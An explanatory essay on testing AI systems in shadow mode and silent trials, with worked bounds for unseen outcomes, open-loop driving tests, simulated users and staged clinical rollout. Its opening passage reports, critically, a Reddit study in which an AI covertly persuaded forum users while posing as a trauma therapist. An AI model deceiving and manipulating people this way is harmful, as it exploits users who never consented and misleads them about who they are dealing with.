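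The university at first defended publication, saying the study produced important insights at minimal risk, though it formally warned the lead researcher. It later said the lead researcher had left before the experiment began. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the university promised stricter reviews that would involve online communities beforehand. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that Zurich's data protection commissioner was also concerned about the profiling of users.

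The researchers were right that volunteers who expect an AI may react differently, but they could have learned much of what they wanted to know in other ways. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without posting anything. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers in controlled experiments. The AI was more persuasive than the experts and raised nearly three times as much money for charity as the canvassers did. These experiments support the Reddit study's claim about the AI's persuasiveness, but not its exact figures or its claim that the AI would go unnoticed in a forum.

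The bioethicist Samia Hurst sets out conditions for studying people without their consent in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The study must pose no more risk than daily life, answer a question that no other method can, and produce knowledge worth having. Researchers must also tell people afterwards, let them withdraw their data, and get permission from whoever is responsible for the community. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission for the Reddit study, and thinks it probably couldn't be called low-risk because the AI posed as a trauma therapist.

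The moderators had helped with other research, so a different study might have been possible. For example, members could have consented to a study in which some replies over the next few months might come from an AI, without knowing which ones. They would probably have been more suspicious of the replies than the unwitting members were, especially at first, but the researchers could have measured how quickly that suspicion faded.

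## Shadow mode: running the AI without anyone responding to it

In shadow mode, an AI works on live cases while people make the decisions as usual, and nobody sees its output or acts on it. Researchers don't have to deceive anyone, because nobody deals with the AI. Developers of driving software use shadow mode, and so do hospitals, where it is usually called a silent trial. (McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial" as other names for it.) The procedure has five steps:

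1. The researchers fix the version of the AI, so that it can't change during the trial.
2. Each new case goes to the AI as it arrives, with only the information available at that moment.
3. The AI's output goes into a log that the people handling the case can't see.
4. Those people decide as they normally would.
5. When the outcome arrives, the researchers compare the AI's output with the human decision, and both with the outcome.

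In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe software that automates this work for pathology laboratories. Three institutions used it to run a model that predicts from ordinary stained slides whether a tumour has a mutation in a gene called EGFR. The software checks for new slides on a schedule, skips those it has already processed, and logs both results and failures. A laboratory can use these logs to see how often the model failed to produce an answer and how long its answers took, which a test on old slides may not reveal.

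Nobody can react to output they never see, so the label effect disappears and the AI's predictions can't change the outcomes that researchers score them against. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a children's hospital hid a model's predictions of how long 1,052 patients would stay. A doctor who had seen a prediction of five days might have planned for five days and so made it come true. Conversely, if doctors act on a warning and prevent the illness, the warning will look like a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that this can make a successful model appear to get worse after launch.

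### Staff who know about the shadow system

Staff may still change their behaviour if they know a hidden system is scoring their decisions (a Hawthorne effect). Doctors might order an extra test or write fuller notes. The trial would then compare the AI with unusually careful doctors, and the AI might also do better than usual if it reads their notes.

The closest evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a tool there that runs on an OpenAI model and shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem in a clinician's work. About half of the clinicians saw the alerts. For the rest, the tool ran in shadow mode, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen.

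In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts ended only slightly fewer visits with a red alert unresolved than clinicians who didn't see them. Penda then told each clinician in the alert group how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues, and the rate fell substantially. But Penda also coached these clinicians, and they could see the alerts, so this is only weak evidence about people who merely know that a hidden system is scoring them.

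Researchers can reduce the problem by promising staff that managers will see only group results. They can also run the AI on records from before they announced the trial. If staff decisions changed noticeably after the announcement, the shadow results may not represent normal work.

### What silent trials have found

An AI often does worse on live cases than it did on old ones. *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing a baby's swollen kidney. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in earlier testing to 0.50 in the silent trial. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen baby with a blockage than to one without, so 0.50 is no better than chance. The babies' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the model's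 AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

The drop was much smaller in *From prediction to practice*, where a hospital tried to predict which patients would miss their MRI appointments. The AUC fell from 0.65 in validation to 0.61 in a silent test of 5,882 appointments over 13 months. The mix of appointments had changed, and so had the recorded reasons for them, which were the model's most useful predictor.

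Neither drop was caused by people's reactions to the AI. If the researchers had gone straight to a live trial, they might have blamed the poor results on doctors' distrust of the AI, when the cause was the model itself.

Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that methods vary widely, that some trials used measures with no clinical value, and that no formal guidelines exist. Saying that an AI passed a silent trial therefore means little without details of what the researchers measured.

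### When the AI would have decided differently

A genetic test can show whether an AI was right about a tumour having the EGFR mutation, because the prediction doesn't change the tumour. Decisions are harder to score because they affect what happens next. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared an AI's choices with doctors' choices in the records of 493 hospital admissions. The AI's choices fitted a set of prescribing rules better. But where the AI and the doctor disagreed, the patient received the doctor's choice, so nobody knows how the AI's choice would have worked. The paper therefore doesn't claim that the AI's choices were better for patients.

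Researchers can still calculate the best and worst possible results for the AI. Suppose that each decision leads to an outcome scored from 0 to 1. The AI and the human agree in a share p of cases, and the average outcome in those cases is m. If u is the unseen average outcome that the AI's choices would have produced in the remaining cases, then

AI's average = pm + (1 − p)u

Since u must lie between 0 and 1,

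pm ≤ AI's average ≤ pm + (1 − p)

If they agree in 92% of cases and the average outcome in those cases is 0.95, the AI's average lies between 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.874 and 0.874 + 0.08 = 0.954. Collecting more cases gives better estimates of both figures but doesn't narrow this range, because its width is the rate of disagreement.

The human's average is known exactly. If the human's choices averaged 0.70 in the cases of disagreement, the human's overall average is 0.874 + (0.08 × 0.70) = 0.930. The AI could be as much as 5.6 points worse or 2.4 points better. These bounds can't show which of them is better, because the AI's untried choices might also have averaged 0.70, but they can show that the difference is small enough to accept. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) derives similar bounds for an AI and a judge, and notes that they tend to be narrow when the two mostly agree.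 An AI that nearly always agrees with the human also has little room to improve on the human's decisions.

The calculation assumes that an outcome depends only on the decision and not on who makes it. That may be false if people will know about the AI. Some patients who would follow a doctor's advice might ignore the same advice from an AI, as Reis and colleagues' experiments suggest. The AI could then lead to worse outcomes than the doctor even in cases where the two agree.

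Researchers can narrow the range by estimating the missing outcomes from similar cases in which a human made the same choice as the AI. This is risky because the human may have had information that the AI lacked, a problem discussed in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). For example, suppose an AI would send a patient home, but the doctor keeps her in hospital because she looks ill. Patients with similar records whom doctors did send home probably looked healthier, so their good outcomes would make the AI's choice seem safer than it was.

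### After the first different move

Each decision in a negotiation or a car journey affects the situation in which the next one is made. Suppose a company runs a negotiating bot in shadow mode alongside a human buyer. The buyer offers £80, and the bot would have offered £70. The supplier's reply and everything after it follow from the £80 offer, so the log contains no information about how the supplier would have responded to £70.

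Even a high rate of agreement on single moves leaves a wide range for the bot's average result. If the bot has a 90% chance of matching the buyer at each move, it will match all ten moves in only about 35% of negotiations (0.9¹⁰). Treating each negotiation as one decision therefore gives a p of 0.35 and a range 65 points wide. In free conversation, two speakers almost never choose exactly the same words, so the range covers nearly everything from 0 to 1.

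The company could instead show the bot the real conversation up to each point and record only its next message. This would reveal bad offers and false statements, but not how a whole conversation with the bot would turn out.

In traffic, the recorded situation can stop making sense within seconds. Imagine a human driving at 15 metres per second with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. The shadow software would have braked at 3 metres per second squared, but the human doesn't brake. After t seconds, the imaginary braking car is this far behind the real one:

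distance = ½ × 3 × t²

After about 3.7 seconds, the distance reaches 20 metres and the recorded car behind runs into the imaginary one. In reality, the driver behind would probably have braked too.

Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, developed a way to limit this problem. A virtual car runs alongside a real one and receives its sensor data but does not control it. Because the sensors measure everything from the real car's position, Wang recalculates where other objects would be relative to the virtual car, and also sets how long each virtual car lasts and how often a new one starts. The recalculation corrects the positions of other road users but can't show how they would have reacted. Frequent restarts keep the test close to reality but prevent small errors from building up as they might on a real journey.

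Developers have used simpler versions for years. In 2016, Teslarati described Tesla's plan to log when its Autopilot software would have acted and compare this with what the driver did. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car with a "ghost mode", in which the software receives sensor data but has no connection to the steering, brakes or accelerator. Other drivers can't react to the software's decisions in this mode, though they may still react to conspicuous sensors.

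Shadow driving is a form of open-loop testing, which means the AI's choices don't affect what happens next, as they would in a closed-loop test in a simulator or on a road. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an open-loop test scores the AI in situations that an expert driver got into, rather than those the AI would have got into itself. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop tests can't measure whether the AI recovers from its own mistakes.

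Better models have not removed this problem. *LaWanle*, published in November 2026, notes that one common open-loop measure rewards models for predicting that the car will keep moving as it was. It also cites tests of dangerous situations in which models that did well in open-loop testing did not do correspondingly well in closed-loop testing.

Open-loop scores can help a developer choose between versions of the same system. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites research by Waymo in which, among models of the same design, those with lower open-loop errors failed less often in closed-loop tests. But the relationship did not hold across different designs, so a company can't safely use these scores to compare its software with a competitor's.

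### Simulated people

A simulator can supply the responses that shadow mode lacks, because simulated drivers or customers can react to whatever the AI does, but their reactions are only as realistic as the simulation. *DriveE2E* (2025) explains that driving researchers can either replay the recorded movements of real road users, who then won't react to the AI's car, or program simulated road users to react, perhaps unrealistically.

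Conversations raise the same difficulty. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 language models playing customers on the same 165 customer service tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative, and more like one another, than the real people were. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. These differences could change how often the AI agent succeeded.

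*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made an agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A company therefore can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

Simulation has a more basic limitation for studying how people will treat a known AI, because the simulator already contains an answer. If its programmers assume that suppliers offer a bot 10% less, the bot will get 10% less. A simulated driver modelled on ordinary traffic won't cut in more closely ahead of a self-driving car unless someone programs it to. A language model playing a supplier might treat a bot differently without being told to, but researchers would have to compare it with real suppliers to know whether the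 difference was realistic.

Simulations are more useful for testing whether a conclusion depends on people's reactions. A company can run its negotiating bot against simulated suppliers who treat it like a human, some who offer it slightly less, and some who exploit every concession. If the bot saves money against all of them, it matters less which kind real suppliers resemble. If it saves money only against the first kind, the company needs evidence from real suppliers before relying on it.

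### From shadow mode to live use

Medical researchers usually recommend moving from shadow mode to live use in stages. The table follows the sequence in *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*.

| Stage | Who sees the AI's output | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Researchers only | Accuracy on live cases, missing data, delays and the number of alerts |
| Pilot | A few users | Whether people understand the output, and when they follow or reject it |
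| Controlled comparison | One group of users but not another | Whether the AI improves results, and what harm it causes |
| Monitoring | All users | Whether performance changes as cases, equipment and working practices change |

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer drugs that act on the immune system. On old notes, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.92 for detecting current side effects. In a three-month silent trial with 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The silent trial's scores also covered the cause of the side effects and how certain the doctor was, so the comparison is not exact.

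The researchers then gave 17 hospital research staff some notes to review with the AI's help and others to review without it. With the AI, the median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242, and the staff agreed with each other much more often. Greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean they were more accurate, since people who accept the same suggestion will agree even if it is wrong. The share of answers that were correct in every detail rose, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.045), and accuracy in grading the severity of side effects did not clearly improve. The silent trial could not have measured any of these effects.

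Live use also shows which of the AI's mistakes people will catch. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 visits to Kenyan clinics where clinicians could see an AI's advice. Doctors who checked the records found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. A shadow trial could have found the harmful recommendations, but it could not have shown how many would end up in the notes.

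After Penda launched its tool, so many clinicians used it at once that it slowed down, and its feedback often arrived too late to be useful. A full-scale shadow run could have recorded the delays, but Penda learned how they affected clinicians by watching them work. Its engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

In the controlled comparison that followed, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who read the notes without knowing who had used it. Some of this improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care, because the tool also flagged gaps in the notes. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance.

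Shadow mode can also go on too long. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that a silent system may withhold information that could help a patient. This is easier to justify at the start, when nobody knows whether the warnings are reliable, than after months of accurate ones. Researchers can address this by deciding in advance how long the silent trial will last and what result would justify moving to a pilot.

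Developers can test self-driving cars in similar stages. After ghost mode, the EDGAR research car can drive itself on public roads with limits on its speed and acceleration, while a safety driver stays ready to take over. This is the first stage at which other road users can react to the software's driving and developers can measure those reactions.

Shadow mode remains useful after launch, because a developer can run a new version of the software in the background while the current version operates. Wang's method allows this, since an earlier automated system can drive the real car instead of a human. The people in the recordings are then already dealing with an AI, and if they know it, their behaviour includes their reaction to knowing. The developer still can't see how they would respond if the new version acted differently from the current one.
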